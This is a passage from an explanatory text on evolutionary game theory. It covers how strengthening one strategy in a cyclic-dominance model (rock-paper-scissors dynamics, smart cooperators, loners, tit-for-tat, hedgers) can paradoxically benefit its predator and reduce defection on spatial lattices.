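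Tainaka averaged each candidate's support over steps 200 to 500 of the simulation. The three candidates had equal support at b = 0, but as b increased, candidate 3 gained support while candidates 1 and 2 lost it. Candidate 1 lost ground to its predator, candidate 3, even though the coverage favoured candidate 1 and the voters switching sides were candidate 3's supporters.

The effect ended when candidate 2 vanished, at b of about 0.41. With only two candidates left, there was no cycle, and stronger coverage reduced candidate 3's support, as expected. Candidate 3 still led until b reached about 0.83, and it disappeared at about 1.22.

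Tainaka compared the simulation with a well-mixed population. His prediction can be rederived from the model's rules. Let P1, P2 and P3 be the candidates' shares. In his units of time, they change at the rates

P1: 2·P1·P2 − 2·P1·P3 + b·P3

P2: 2·P2·P3 − 2·P1·P2

P3: 2·P1·P3 − 2·P2·P3 − b·P3

For P2 to stay constant, P1 and P3 must be equal. For P3 to stay constant, P1 must exceed P2 by b/2. Since the shares add up to 1,

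P1 = P3 = (2 + b)/6

P2 = (1 − b)/3

At b = 0.3, candidates 1 and 3 each have 38 per cent of the voters and candidate 2 has 23 per cent. Candidate 2 disappears only when b reaches 1.

Tainaka wrote that this well-mixed theory "never explains the paradox". That is too strong, because candidate 3's share already rises with b in the formula, despite the damage. The formula does not explain why candidate 1 loses support, why candidate 3 pulls ahead of candidate 1, or why candidate 2 vanishes so early, because these effects depend on how voters are arranged.

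Candidate 2 wins voters only from 3 and loses them only to 1, so its support is steady only if its supporters meet supporters of 1 and 3 equally often. In a well-mixed population, 1 and 3 must therefore have equal shares. On a lattice, meetings also depend on how supporters are arranged, so 3 can have more supporters than 1 if each supporter of 3 has fewer supporters of 2 nearby than each supporter of 1 does.

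To explain the result, Tainaka used a pair approximation, a calculation that tracks pairs of neighbours as well as each candidate's share of the vote. He found that candidate 2's supporters increasingly clump together as b rises. Voters inside a clump meet only one another, so he argued that one can roughly ignore candidate 2. Between candidates 1 and 3, candidate 3 has the advantage as long as b is below 0.83. The argument fits the simulation, but it is rough because it ignores the only candidate who wins voters from 3 by consultation.

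In 1995 Tainaka studied the subject again, this time with unequal invasion rates. Szabó and Fáth report that he varied one rate, kept the other two equal, and calculated the effect with the pair approximation. The shares changed as the well-mixed formula predicts. The approximation also predicted that oscillations from a random starting state would keep growing, but on a square lattice they die down.

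The same review gives an example using prisoner's dilemma strategies, in a cycle where defectors beat cooperators, cooperators beat tit-for-tat, and tit-for-tat beats defectors. An outside force replaced randomly chosen tit-for-tat players with cooperators, which ended up benefiting defectors because they prey on cooperators.

### Whether the weakest strategy is the most common

Frean and Abraham (2001), in *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest*, concluded that weakening a species increases its population, and that the least competitive of the three species can be expected to have the largest.

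The first conclusion follows from the formula for any set of rates, since a strategy's own rate appears only in the denominator of its share. The second depends on the order of the cycle, because the predator of the fastest invader has the largest share, and that predator may or may not be the slowest invader. The table gives the formula's shares for Durrett and Levin's rates and for Mansfield's.

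| Invasion rates | Prey of the slowest | Share of the slowest | Share of the middle | Share of the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 (Durrett and Levin) | The fastest | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 (Mansfield) | The middle | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The slowest strategy has the largest share if it beats the fastest one and the second largest if it beats the middle one. If both orders are equally likely, the slowest is therefore expected to have the largest share. For rates of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, the average shares are 0.425 for the slowest, 0.325 for the middle and 0.25 for the fastest. In a particular cycle, though, the slowest can come second, as it did on He and colleagues' lattice. Frean and Abraham also found that, where a finite population oscillates, the least competitive species is the least likely to die out.

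Frean and Abraham concluded that selection within a species favours its most competitive members, even though weakness increases the species' numbers. The most competitive members leave more copies of themselves than their slower relatives do, and as they spread, the species as a whole shrinks. They compare this in their abstract to the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals ruin a shared resource by each taking more of it, except that here the decline helps to preserve all three species.

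Mansfield describes the simulation behind this conclusion, in which Frean and Abraham let the rock species' invasion rate evolve and held the other two rates fixed. The faster rock became on average, the rarer it was. The well-mixed formula gives a rough size for the loss at the rates in the table. If rock's rate rose from 0.4 to 1 while its prey invaded at 0.6 and its predator at 1, rock's share would fall from 30 to 23 per cent.

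The rise in the rate may have a limit. In a similar lattice model, Johnson and Seinen found in 2002 that the evolving rate eventually stopped increasing. They argued that selection between local communities holds it back, because communities with very aggressive members are unstable. Mansfield accepts the finding but disputes the explanation. He measured the stability of local communities in several ways and found no sign of such selection. He thinks the tendency of extremely competitive individuals to die out in their own neighbourhoods is enough to explain the limit.

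### When killing and reproduction are separate events

In all these models, an invader takes over its victim's site in a single step. In many ecological models, a predator first kills its prey, leaving an empty site that any neighbour can then reproduce into. Researchers disagree about how well the advantage of the weakest persists in these two-step models.

Menezes, Moura and Pereira (2019), in *Uneven rock-paper-scissors models*, halved the rate at which one of three species killed its prey. On a 750 by 750 lattice, the weakened species ended up with 40 per cent of the population, its prey with 38 per cent and its predator with 22 per cent. The single-step formula, with rates of 0.5, 1 and 1, gives 40, 40 and 20 per cent. That comparison is not in their paper, but it suggests that splitting the process made little difference to the shares.

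Survival was less predictable on small lattices. Menezes and colleagues ran a million simulations of 250 generations each on 50 by 50 lattices, varying how weak the weak species was and how much individuals moved. When only one species survived, it was not always the weak one. They noted that this contradicts earlier work and attributed the difference to the earlier model's single-step replacement.

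Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2021), in *Weak species in rock-paper-scissors models*, instead emphasise the size of the lattice. Large oscillations after a random start can wipe out a species, so they used a lattice of 1,000 by 1,000 sites and weakened one species gradually, starting each simulation from the final state of the previous one. The weak species was generally more common than its predator, and it was about as common as its prey until its killing rate fell to half the normal level.

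The two groups' results largely agree for large lattices, where a species that kills more slowly does well but its prey also benefits. The results differ mainly on which species survives when the lattice is too small for all three.

Avelino and colleagues also found that the advantage depends on the kind of weakness. When they reduced a species' reproduction rate instead of its killing rate, it was slightly more common than its predator but less common than its prey by a larger margin, so its share was always below the average of the other two. When they reduced both rates together, the prey became the most common species, followed by the weak species and then its predator.

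In tests of cycles with two weak species, both became more common than the strong species when their killing rate was below about 60 per cent of normal. When both instead reproduced more slowly, only the predator of the strong species benefited.

When the weak species kills more slowly, more of its prey survive, and they limit the numbers of its own predator. Reproducing more slowly gives it no such protection, because it still kills as many prey as before but refills fewer of the empty sites. This explanation is consistent with the simulations, although Avelino and colleagues do not give it.

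The separation also changes the well-mixed result. Avelino and colleagues' equations have an equilibrium in which a species that kills at half the normal rate makes up 50 per cent of the living population and the other two make up 25 per cent each. They show that this equilibrium is always unstable. On a lattice the three species can coexist, and their shares are much closer to those of the single-step formula. This is probably because a predator's offspring often fill the neighbouring site it has emptied, so the two events together work like one invasion.

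The imitation rule in the lattice prisoner's dilemma does not need this approximation. When a cooperator copies a defector, the number of cooperators falls by one and the number of defectors rises by one at the same time, so defectors have no separate reproduction rate that the temptation could change.

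## Why defection falls as temptation rises in the smart-cooperator model

In the smart-cooperator model, the invasion rates follow from the payoffs and the arrangement of players on the lattice instead of being set in advance, so the share formula is only a guide to how a higher temptation will affect defection. Lee and colleagues determined the effect by simulation. They fixed the fine at U = 1, the reward at W = 0.5, the enforcers' cost at G = 0.6 and the sucker's payoff at S = −0.1, and compared the stationary fractions at different temptations. They used the lattice sizes, noise and running time described earlier.

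At temptation T = 1, defectors dominated and smart cooperators (M) were practically extinct. M's share was proportional to the mutation rate, so M survived only because random strategy changes kept reintroducing it. As temptation rose above 1, the defectors' share fell gradually and M's share was much higher.

Lee and colleagues attribute M's failure at T = 1 to its high cost. But M's cost is the same at every temptation, and T does not appear in any payoff from an encounter with M. The recovery must therefore begin with interactions between defectors and plain cooperators.

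### Faster invasion of cooperators

A defector with n cooperating neighbours and no M neighbours earns nT. A cooperator earns 2.9 if one of its four neighbours defects and the rest cooperate, and 1.8 if two defect and the rest cooperate. The next table, which is not in the paper, gives the temptation T above which the defector earns more than the cooperator.

| Cooperators next to the defector | Against a cooperator with one defecting neighbour | Against a cooperator with two |
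|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2.90 | 1.80 |

At T = 1, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4 and soon converts a neighbour. The two defectors then earn 3 each, barely more than the 2.9 that the cooperators around them earn. If a third joins them in a row, the one in the middle earns only 2 and tends to switch back. At T = 1.6, the middle defector earns 3.2, so it can keep defecting and convert the cooperators on either side. Defectors should therefore replace cooperators much faster at T = 1.6 than at T = 1.

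This affects M because plain cooperators displace it. When temptation is low, cooperators spread quickly through M's territory and defectors are slow to remove them. If cooperators eliminate M, no remaining strategy can beat defectors, so defectors then displace the cooperators.

*The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* describes the same sequence in a lattice model where tit-for-tat players take M's place. When those players were too weak against cooperators, cooperators wiped them out locally, which broke the cycle and left the cooperators exposed to defectors.

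At a higher temptation, defectors remove cooperators before the cooperators have overrun all the clusters of enforcers (M). The surviving enforcers then border on defectors, whom they can beat when grouped together, and they take over much of the ground that defectors have just won from cooperators.

Lee and colleagues demonstrated only parts of this account. They measured the fall in defection and, in the experiment with prepared blocks, watched each strategy invade another. That experiment used only one temptation value, T = 1.6, and a much smaller fine (0.2) than the main simulations, so it does not show the cycle changing as T rises. They connect the two results using the general finding that supporting one member of a cycle mostly benefits its predator. The faster removal of cooperators and the resulting benefit to M are inferences.

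Szolnoki and Perc (2017) came closer to testing that link in *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in neutral populations*. They placed two populations on one square lattice. Players earned payoffs only from neighbours in their own population but could copy neighbours from either. Defectors invaded the cooperators in their own population, while cooperators invaded the other population's defectors, who could not exploit them. This produced a cycle of four strategies.

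Szolnoki and Perc held temptation at 1.05 in one population and raised it in the other. Cooperators became rarer where temptation rose, while the other population's cooperators, who prey on the defectors there, became more common. This supports the claim that a higher temptation lets defectors invade cooperators faster, which helps the defectors' predator. However, the defectors with the higher temptation also became more common. That fits the earlier point about cycles with an even number of members and shows that a gain for the predator is not enough to make defection fall.

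### Where the effect appears

Lee and colleagues tested how general the reversal was by combining 11 values of the cost G with 11 values of the fine U. For each of the 121 combinations, they mapped each strategy's share across a range of temptations and rewards, with S fixed at −0.1.

When G was too high, M could not function and defectors took over almost everywhere, unless the fine was severe. A severe fine gave M a chance to replace defectors, especially at high temptations. Lee and colleagues conclude that defection falls as T rises over a broad range of parameters.

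When enforcement is costly, small groups of M players earn more than the defectors around them only if the fine is severe. The following calculation is not from the paper. Two adjacent M players surrounded by defectors earn 1 + W − 4G each, and the defectors beside them earn −U. The M players therefore earn more only if the fine U is greater than 4G − 1 − W. At W = 0.5 and G = 0.6, U must exceed 0.9, which is just below the fine of 1 in the main simulations.

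The same condition applies to a defector that has just converted at a straight border and has a single M behind it. The convert earns slightly more than the defector in front of it when the fine is 1, but would earn 0.7 less and probably revert if the fine were 0.2.

When G was small, defection stayed at a minimal level, but plain cooperators gained the most. M dominated only when G was very small and the reward was below a threshold. The size of the fine made almost no difference there because so few defectors remained to be fined.

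That threshold depended sensitively on the temptation, even though T does not affect the payoffs when C and M meet. Lee and colleagues took this as a clue that the contest between C and M depends on the third strategy. If defectors remove more of the cooperators that threaten M when the temptation is higher, the reward should be able to rise further before cooperators displace M.

### Harsher fines and cheaper enforcement

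The same reasoning led Lee and colleagues to expect other reversals. When they increased the fine at W = 0.2, G = 0.2 and T = 2, defection fell only slightly. M, the strategy that imposes the fine, lost more than defectors did, while plain cooperators gained. They attribute this to the harsher fine weakening defectors, which indirectly harms M, because M spreads by replacing defectors, and helps the plain cooperators that defectors exploit.

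By the share formula, the share of plain cooperators rises if a harsher fine speeds up M's invasion of defectors, because M is their prey. The shares of defectors and M fall in the same proportion, so M loses more percentage points if it is more common than defectors.

As an invented example, suppose defectors invade cooperators at rate 4 and cooperators invade M at rate 1. If the rate at which M invades defectors doubles from 0.5 to 1, defectors fall from 18 to 17 per cent of the population, M falls from 73 to 67 per cent, and cooperators rise from 9 to 17 per cent.

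The fine probably doesn't speed up M's invasion much at these payoffs, though. Even with no fine, two adjacent M players among defectors earn 0.4 each and the defectors beside them earn nothing, so a defector who compares incomes with one of these M players already switches with probability 0.98.

A harsher fine probably matters more to defectors who touch both M and plain cooperators. It takes away part of what they earn by exploitation, so they are less likely to be copied and invade cooperators more slowly. By the formula, this slower invasion also raises the cooperators' share and lowers M's, but it raises the defectors' share. The opposing effects on defectors could explain why their numbers barely changed.

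Lowering G, the cost to M, has a similar indirect effect. At W = 0.6, U = 0.6 and T = 1.5, it helped plain cooperators more than it helped M, although G appears only in M's payoffs. With a lower G, M invades defectors faster, which gives cooperators more M to invade. The cooperators' advantage over M also shrinks, so they invade M more slowly. Both changes favour cooperators in the formula, the second because slower invasion leaves them more M to invade.

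The next table compares the formula's predictions with the simulation results. The effects on invasion rates are inferred from the payoffs, and the predictions assume that all three strategies persist.

| Change | Likely effect on invasion rates | Prediction from the formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher T | D invades C faster, M invades D more slowly | M rises, C falls, D may rise or fall | M rises, D falls |
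| Higher U | M invades D faster, D invades C more slowly | C rises, M falls, D may rise or fall | C rises, M falls, D falls slightly |
| Lower G | M invades D faster, C invades M more slowly | C rises, D falls, M may rise or fall | C rises more than M |

Larger rewards can similarly increase defection. In the public goods game with rewarding cooperators, Szolnoki and Perc found that a large enough reward let the rewarding cooperators eliminate defectors. A larger reward also let plain cooperators survive, and defectors then returned through the cycle described earlier. The defectors' share rose with the reward, most steeply when the cost of rewarding was high. Defectors disappeared again only when the reward was larger still and the cost of rewarding was moderate.

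### Limits of the explanation

The share formula cannot describe the whole fall in defection, because there is no full cycle at T = 1. M is missing there, and defectors dominate because cooperators cannot resist them alone. In a full cycle, the defectors' share is always below v2/(v2 + v3), where v2 is the rate at which cooperators invade M and v3 is the rate at which M invades defectors. If v2 is twice v3, for example, defectors always make up less than two-thirds of the population.

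Part of the decline in defection therefore comes from M's recovery from near extinction. Once all three strategies are well established, a further rise in T can shift their shares as the formula describes. The stationary fractions do not separate these two stages or settle how plain cooperators should respond. According to the formula, their share falls as T rises, but if they are almost extinct at T = 1, it must first increase as the cycle forms.

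A higher temptation also strengthens defectors against M wherever all three strategies meet. At the payoffs of the main simulations, an M on a straight border with defectors earns 2.1. A defector facing it, with one M, two cooperators and one defector as neighbours, earns 2T − 1. This payoff is 1 at T = 1 and exceeds 2.1 when T is above 1.55, at which point the M may copy the defector. This slows M's invasion of defectors, which raises the defectors' share according to the formula. Defection can fall only if the faster removal of cooperators has a larger effect than this slowdown.

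Changing several rates at once can even destroy a cycle. When Szolnoki and Perc raised the temptation in both populations together, cooperators died out above T = 2.85, which they attribute to the simultaneous change in invasion rates. When they raised only the second temptation, all four strategies could persist at much higher values.

Lee and colleagues did not measure the invasion rates. They could have done so by repeating the prepared-block experiment at several temptations, with the payoffs of the main simulations, and measuring how fast the borders moved. Szolnoki and colleagues note in their review that the shares on a large enough lattice depend only on the invasion rates, so these measurements would show whether the rates change as the explanation requires, and by enough to account for the fall in defection.

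They also kept S at −0.1 throughout. Varying S would be a cleaner test than varying T, because it would not raise the payoff of defectors next to M. A more negative S lowers the payoff of cooperators beside defectors, so defectors should invade them faster. Cooperators next to both defectors and M would also be weaker against M. Both changes reduce the defectors' share in the formula, so if the explanation is right, a more negative S should also lower defection, as long as the cycle survives.

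### Whether fewer defectors means higher income

Lee and colleagues report the shares of the strategies but not the average payoff. Fewer defectors do not necessarily mean a higher average payoff, because M gives up some of its own payoff to enforce cooperation and its fines destroy payoff too. The combined payoffs of each pair, calculated here from the model's matrix, show how large these losses can be.

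| Pair | Combined payoff | At W = 0.5, G = 0.6, U = 1, S = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| C and C | 2 | 2 |
| M and C | 2 + W − G | 1.9 |
| M and M | 2(1 + W − G) | 1.8 |
| C and D | T + S | T − 0.1 |
| D and D | 0 | 0 |
| M and D | −(G + U) | −1.6 |

An encounter between M and a defector is worse for the population than one between two defectors. A two-by-two block of M players among defectors lowers total income by 5.6, even though the block tends to grow. A three-by-three block raises it by 2.4 because more of its encounters are between M players. The return of M players should therefore make the population richer than it was under near-universal defection, if they form large clusters.

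Further increases in T are harder to judge. In the earlier well-mixed example, doubling the rate at which defectors invade cooperators moves the population from equal thirds to one-half M and a quarter each of the other two strategies. If T rises from 1.2 to 1.6 at the same time, average income per encounter rises from 0.37 to 0.42. Nearly half of that gain comes from the larger T itself, which defectors collect whenever they exploit a cooperator.

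Above T = 1.9, a defector and the cooperator it exploits earn more in total than two enforcers (M players) do, so replacing such a pair with two enforcers would reduce total income as well as defection.

Plain cooperators can also displace a population with a higher payoff. In the simulations with W = 0.6, a population of only M would earn 1.6 − G per encounter, which is more than the plain cooperators' 1 whenever G is below 0.6. Plain cooperators still spread by free-riding on the enforcement. However, M's extra payoff depends on the model's assumption that a larger reward doesn't lower anyone's payoff.

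In related models, the policy that produced the most cooperation often did not produce the highest total payoff. Nguyen and colleagues simulated punishers and rewarders on a square lattice and found that punishers did more to sustain cooperation, but rewarders did more to raise total payoff. Each act of punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the defector without raising anyone else's, whereas a reward raises total payoff if the recipient gains more than the giver loses.

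*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) reports the same contrast in a well-mixed population of 50 players. As punishment became more damaging relative to its cost, total payoff usually fell, while more effective rewards generally raised it.

They also modelled an outside institution that fined defectors, and subtracted its spending from the players' total payoff. When each unit it spent reduced a defector's payoff by three units, the net total was highest at a fine of about 1.6, with about 80 per cent of players cooperating. Larger fines could bring cooperation close to 100 per cent, but they lowered the net total.

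## The same reversal with loners, tit-for-tat and hedgers

In 2002, more than twenty years before the smart-cooperator model, Szabó and Hauert found that defectors became rarer as temptation rose in a lattice game without fines or rewards. Their third strategy was the loner, who declines the game and takes a small fixed income. Later models used tit-for-tat players, who pay to inspect their partners, and a similar strategy called the hedger. Each of the three can form a cycle with cooperators and defectors, but the evidence that higher temptation reduces defection is much stronger for loners than for the other two.

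### Loners: an option to stay out

In Szabó and Hauert's voluntary prisoner's dilemma, either player can refuse to take part. If either does, both receive a fixed payoff σ between 0 and 1. Each entry below is the payoff to the strategy on the left, and b is the temptation.

| | Against C | Against D | Against a loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| C earns | 1 | 0 | σ |
| D earns | b | 0 | σ |
| Loner earns | σ | σ | σ |

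Szabó and Fáth compare the game to a job that two workers could do together. If either declines, both take separate jobs that pay less than successful collaboration but more than a joint job on which both shirk.

A loner treats everyone alike, so it is not an enforcer in the sense used so far. A defector even earns more from a loner (σ) than from another defector (nothing). Loners harm defectors only because defectors cannot exploit them.

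The next table gives the incomes behind each link of the cycle on a square lattice, with σ = 0.3 and b = 1.5. These calculations are not in the paper.

| Invader | Residents | Invader's income | Income of a resident beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defector | Cooperators | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| One loner | Defectors | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| One cooperator | Loners | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Two adjacent cooperators | Loners | 1.9 | 1.2 |
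| Two adjacent defectors | Loners | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Defectors invade cooperators as before. Loners invade defectors more easily than smart cooperators do, because a loner needs no allies. It collects 0.3 from each of its four neighbours, while a defector whose neighbours are one loner and three defectors collects 0.3 in total.

Cooperators have an advantage over loners only when they have at least one cooperating neighbor. A single cooperator earns the same as the loners around it, so it is as likely to gain a partner as to disappear. If it gains one, the pair earns more than the loners and can grow. A single defector among loners has the same even odds, but a second defector lowers the payoff of both, so defectors cannot spread there.

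This does not create a lasting cycle in a well-mixed population. Cooperators and defectors earn the same from loners and nothing from defectors, but a defector earns b from each cooperator, while a cooperator earns only 1. Defectors therefore out-earn cooperators whenever any cooperators are present, and the ratio of cooperators to defectors keeps falling. Once cooperators are scarce, defectors earn less than σ on average and loners replace them. Szabó and Hauert found that the population ends up consisting of loners, whatever the starting mixture. They note that voluntary participation can produce lasting oscillations in a well-mixed population if people play in groups larger than two.

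### What happens to defection on the lattice

The three strategies can coexist on the square lattice. Szabó and Hauert simulated the game with σ = 0.3 and noise K = 0.1, mostly on lattices of 400 by 400 players. When the temptation b was below 1.0262, loners died out and left a mixture of cooperators and defectors. As b increased above that value, the loners' share rose steadily and the defectors' share fell steadily.

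Loners spread by replacing defectors, so they survive only if there are enough defectors. Below a temptation of about b = 1.026 there are too few, and the game is the ordinary two-strategy one, in which defection increases with temptation. Above that value loners survive, and defection declines as temptation rises. Cooperators at this noise level would disappear slightly above b = 1.03 without loners, but Szabó and Fáth report that they survive at any temptation when loners are present.

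The loner game fits the share formula better than the smart-cooperator game does, because a higher temptation has less effect on the other two invasions. A loner always earns 4σ, or 1.2 here. A defector with no cooperators nearby earns σ for each loner it touches, whatever the value of b. Temptation also doesn't affect a cooperator that compares itself with a loner.

Temptation does matter where all three strategies meet. A defector with one cooperator and one loner beside it earns at least b + 0.3, which is more than a loner earns at any temptation b above 1. That defector still switches to the loner strategy in 12 per cent of comparisons at b = 1.1, but in only about 0.2 per cent at b = 1.5, so a further increase in temptation hardly harms loners.

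Meanwhile, defectors keep gaining against cooperators. A defector with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours earns 2b, which is more than a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting one earns only if b is above 1.5. Raising b further therefore mainly helps defectors invade cooperators faster. According to the formula, this increases the loners' share and reduces the shares of cooperators and defectors. The calculation supports Szabó and Fáth's explanation that the defectors' predator benefits, though it does not measure the invasion rates.

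Even with fewer defectors, the population remained far from full cooperation. Average income was above the 1.2 that a loner earns from its four neighbours, but far below the 4 that each player would earn if everyone cooperated. Loners limit the gain because any pair that includes one earns a total of only 2σ, or 0.6. A defector and the cooperator it exploits earn b between them, so replacing both with loners removes a defector but lowers the pair's total payoff.

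Cooperators earned more on average than defectors, even though defectors invaded them. The average includes cooperators deep inside clusters, who earn up to 4, and defectors with no cooperators left to exploit. But invasion depends only on the incomes of neighbouring players.

The shares of the three strategies stabilize on this lattice, but Szabó and Hauert found that they can oscillate across the whole population on random regular graphs. Szabó and Fáth cite an experiment in which human volunteers went through a similar cycle.

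### The cycle can depend on how players break ties

The coin toss between a lone cooperator and its loner neighbours is essential on a full lattice. In *Mobility restores the mechanism which supports cooperation in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma*, Cardinot, O'Riordan and colleagues (2019) ran the game under two imitation rules. The usual noisy rule produced the cycle for almost any combination of b and σ. Under the other rule, players considered copying a neighbour only if that neighbour earned strictly more.

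With b = 1.4 and σ = 0.5, cooperators soon went extinct under the stricter rule. Defectors spread first and loners then replaced them, as under the noisy rule, but cooperators did not recover. Players surrounded by loners mostly earn the same as those loners, so under the stricter rule few of them change strategy. The population stopped changing, with a few isolated defectors left among a mass of loners. For most combinations of b and σ, loners became the dominant strategy.

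Cardinot and colleagues restored the cycle by leaving some sites empty and letting players move to adjacent empty sites. Players doing worse than their neighbourhood were more likely to move. When players occupied between about 59 per cent and nearly all of the sites, the three strategies again coexisted over a wide range of payoffs, even under the strict rule. Loners displaced most of the defectors early on, and the surviving clusters of cooperators then expanded into the loners' territory.

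The reversal with loners therefore does not need punishment, but on a full lattice it requires players who sometimes copy a neighbour that is no better off. The smart-cooperator cycle depends less on such copying, because a lone cooperator among smart cooperators earns clearly more than they do.

### A harsher public goods game

Szabó and Hauert found a related reversal with larger groups in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*. Each player on a square lattice plays with its four neighbours. Cooperators each contribute 1 to a common pot, which is multiplied by r. Loners take σ = 1 instead of a share of the pot.

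In a full group of five, a cooperator gets back only r/5 of its own contribution, so a lower r makes the dilemma harsher. When everyone had to take part, cooperators died out below r = 4.526. When players could abstain, loners survived below r = 4.6005, and all three strategies coexisted down to r = 2. As r decreased toward 2, the defectors' share fell to zero in proportion to r − 2.

Here too, loners appear just before the point at which cooperators would die out without them. But the fall in defection near r = 2 probably has a different cause from the fall in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma. Each player in a group of only cooperators earns r − 1, and a loner earns 1. As r approaches 2, cooperators lose their advantage over loners and should invade them more and more slowly. By the share formula, the defectors' share should fall to zero as this invasion rate does. Szabó and Hauert also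 found that cooperators and loners had equal shares in this limit, which is consistent with the formula if defectors replace cooperators about as fast as loners replace defectors.

Below r = 2, defection is absent but so is cooperation. Loners earn more than even a group of cooperators, and they take over.

### Tit-for-tat with an inspection cost

Tit-for-tat (TFT) resembles the smart cooperator without its fines and rewards. If it can recognise defectors at no cost, it does not produce a cycle. In *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, TFT and plain cooperators both earn nothing from defectors and the same amount as each other from every other partner. Large lattices that started with some TFT players ended with only TFT and cooperators.

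That paper shows why defectors cannot prevent this. In a four-by-four block of TFT players, each of the four in the middle has at least two TFT neighbours and earns at least 2. A defector that reaches them can touch at most one plain cooperator, so it earns at most b, which is below 2. These four players therefore survive, and their strategy spreads.

Plain cooperators need an advantage over TFT to complete the cycle. Szabó and Fáth observe that in most spatial models, when temptation is high enough, any outside support for cooperators against TFT is sufficient. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs*, provided this support by deducting a cost c from TFT players' payoffs in every encounter for monitoring their partners' behavior.

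| | Against C | Against D | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| C earns | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D earns | b | 0 | 0 |
| TFT earns | 1 − c | −c | 1 − c |

The matrix leaves out what a TFT player loses by cooperating with a defector in their first round. This is reasonable if players meet many times before anyone changes strategy.

In every column, TFT earns exactly c less than a plain cooperator. In a well-mixed population, everyone faces the same mixture of partners, so TFT keeps losing ground to cooperators. Defectors then take over from the cooperators. Because the sucker's payoff is zero here, TFT cannot recover any of its cost by avoiding it, as the smart cooperator can.

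Szolnoki and colleagues mention earlier work in which TFT sustained cooperation in finite well-mixed populations where mutation kept reintroducing the strategies. On a lattice, cooperation can survive without mutation because TFT players form groups.

The paper does not include these calculations, but incomes in such a group are easy to work out. A TFT player with j neighbours that are TFT or plain cooperators earns j − 4c. A defector with no plain cooperators beside it earns 0, however many TFT neighbours it has.

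| TFT player's position among defectors | Income | Earns more than neighbouring defectors if |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | −4c | never |
| In an adjacent pair | 1 − 4c | c is below 0.25 |
| In a two-by-two block | 2 − 4c | c is below 0.5 |
| On a straight border | 3 − 4c | c is below 0.75 |

A single cooperator can invade TFT. Where there are no defectors, every player receives 4 from its neighbours and only TFT has the inspection cost, so a cooperator's payoff is 4c higher whatever the shape of the border. A higher inspection cost therefore helps both cooperators and defectors against TFT. Both effects raise the defectors' share in the formula, and if the cost is high enough, the cycle collapses.

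Szolnoki and colleagues mapped which strategies survive at each combination of b and c, using lattices of 400 to 5,000 players per side. At b = 1.99, almost the highest temptation they allowed, all three strategies coexisted as long as c was below 0.468. This limit is close to 0.5, the value at which members of a two-by-two block of TFT players stop earning more than neighbouring defectors. At c = 0.468, a block member earns only 0.13 more than a neighbouring defector, and a defector that compares itself with that member switches to TFT 78 per cent of the time.

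As temptation rose, so did the inspection cost above which only defectors survived. At some inspection costs, low temptation therefore led to universal defection, while higher temptation allowed all three strategies to coexist. Szolnoki and colleagues explain this by the same benefit to the defectors' predator, which here is tit-for-tat (TFT).

This evidence is about survival thresholds and does not measure how the defectors' share changes with temptation once all three strategies coexist. Szabó and Fáth say that a higher temptation reduces defection in cycles with either TFT or loners, but the shares they show as evidence come from the loner game.

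Changing how TFT players treat one another can also alter the outcome. In *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game*, a weakened form of TFT could take over the whole lattice.

### Hedgers

Guo, Song and colleagues (2020), in *A novel route to cyclic dominance in voluntary social dilemmas*, put loners and conditional cooperators into the same game. Their fourth strategy, the hedger, pays a cost α to learn what its partner will do, then cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. Guo, Song and colleagues describe hedgers as risk-averse because they pay for certainty that nobody will exploit them.

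Among cooperators, defectors and hedgers, the payoffs are the same as in the TFT game, with α in place of c. A hedger earns 1 − α from a cooperator or another hedger and −α from a defector. When one player is a loner, both receive σ, and α is not deducted from the hedger's payoff. The new feature is competition between two strategies that can each act as the defectors' predator.

Hedgers close the cycle in the same way as TFT. Guo and colleagues simulated the game on square lattices with σ = 0.3 and K = 0.1, the same values Szabó and Hauert used, and raised b from 1 to 2. At very low temptation, only cooperators and defectors survived. At higher temptation, the result depended mostly on the cost of hedging.

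| Hedging cost α | Strategy that completed the cycle |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Hedgers, who stayed abundant over the whole range of temptation |
| 0.22 | Loners at low temptation, hedgers at high temptation |
| 0.40 | Loners |

There was also a narrow range of intermediate costs in which all four strategies coexisted.

The incomes calculated here for small groups suggest why a high cost favours loners. At α = 0.4, two adjacent hedgers surrounded by defectors earn −0.6 each while the defectors beside them earn nothing, so the hedgers soon switch to defection. Even a single loner in the same position earns 0.9 more than its neighbours.

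The result at α = 0.22 is more relevant to the reversal, because raising the temptation there changed which predator survived. Hedgers can displace loners directly, since two adjacent hedgers among loners earn 1.68 each and the loners earn 1.2. But hedgers are more vulnerable to scattered cooperators. A lone cooperator surrounded by hedgers earns 4α, or 0.88, more than each of them, whereas one surrounded by loners earns no more than they do. Cooperators are probably common enough at low temptation to wipe out the hedgers. As temptation rises, defectors remove more of those cooperators, which would allow hedgers to survive and replace the loners. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

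They measured how many players switched from one strategy to another. At b = 1.5 and a low hedging cost, the number of cooperators who became defectors in a Monte Carlo step equalled the number of defectors who became hedgers and the number of hedgers who became cooperators. They call these numbers invasion rates, but the numbers are the balanced flows described earlier. These flows confirm that the strategies form a cycle, but they don't show how readily one strategy replaces another at a border, which the share formula needs.

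In a further test at b = 2 and α = 0.32, Guo and colleagues placed three clusters of cooperators among defectors on the same lattice. One cluster was large and unprotected. The other two were small, one surrounded by a thin layer of hedgers and the other by a thin layer of loners. Defectors quickly invaded the large cluster. The small clusters turned into mixtures of cooperators, defectors and the protecting strategy, and these mixtures spread across the lattice. A thin layer of either predator therefore helped cooperators more than being in a large cluster did.

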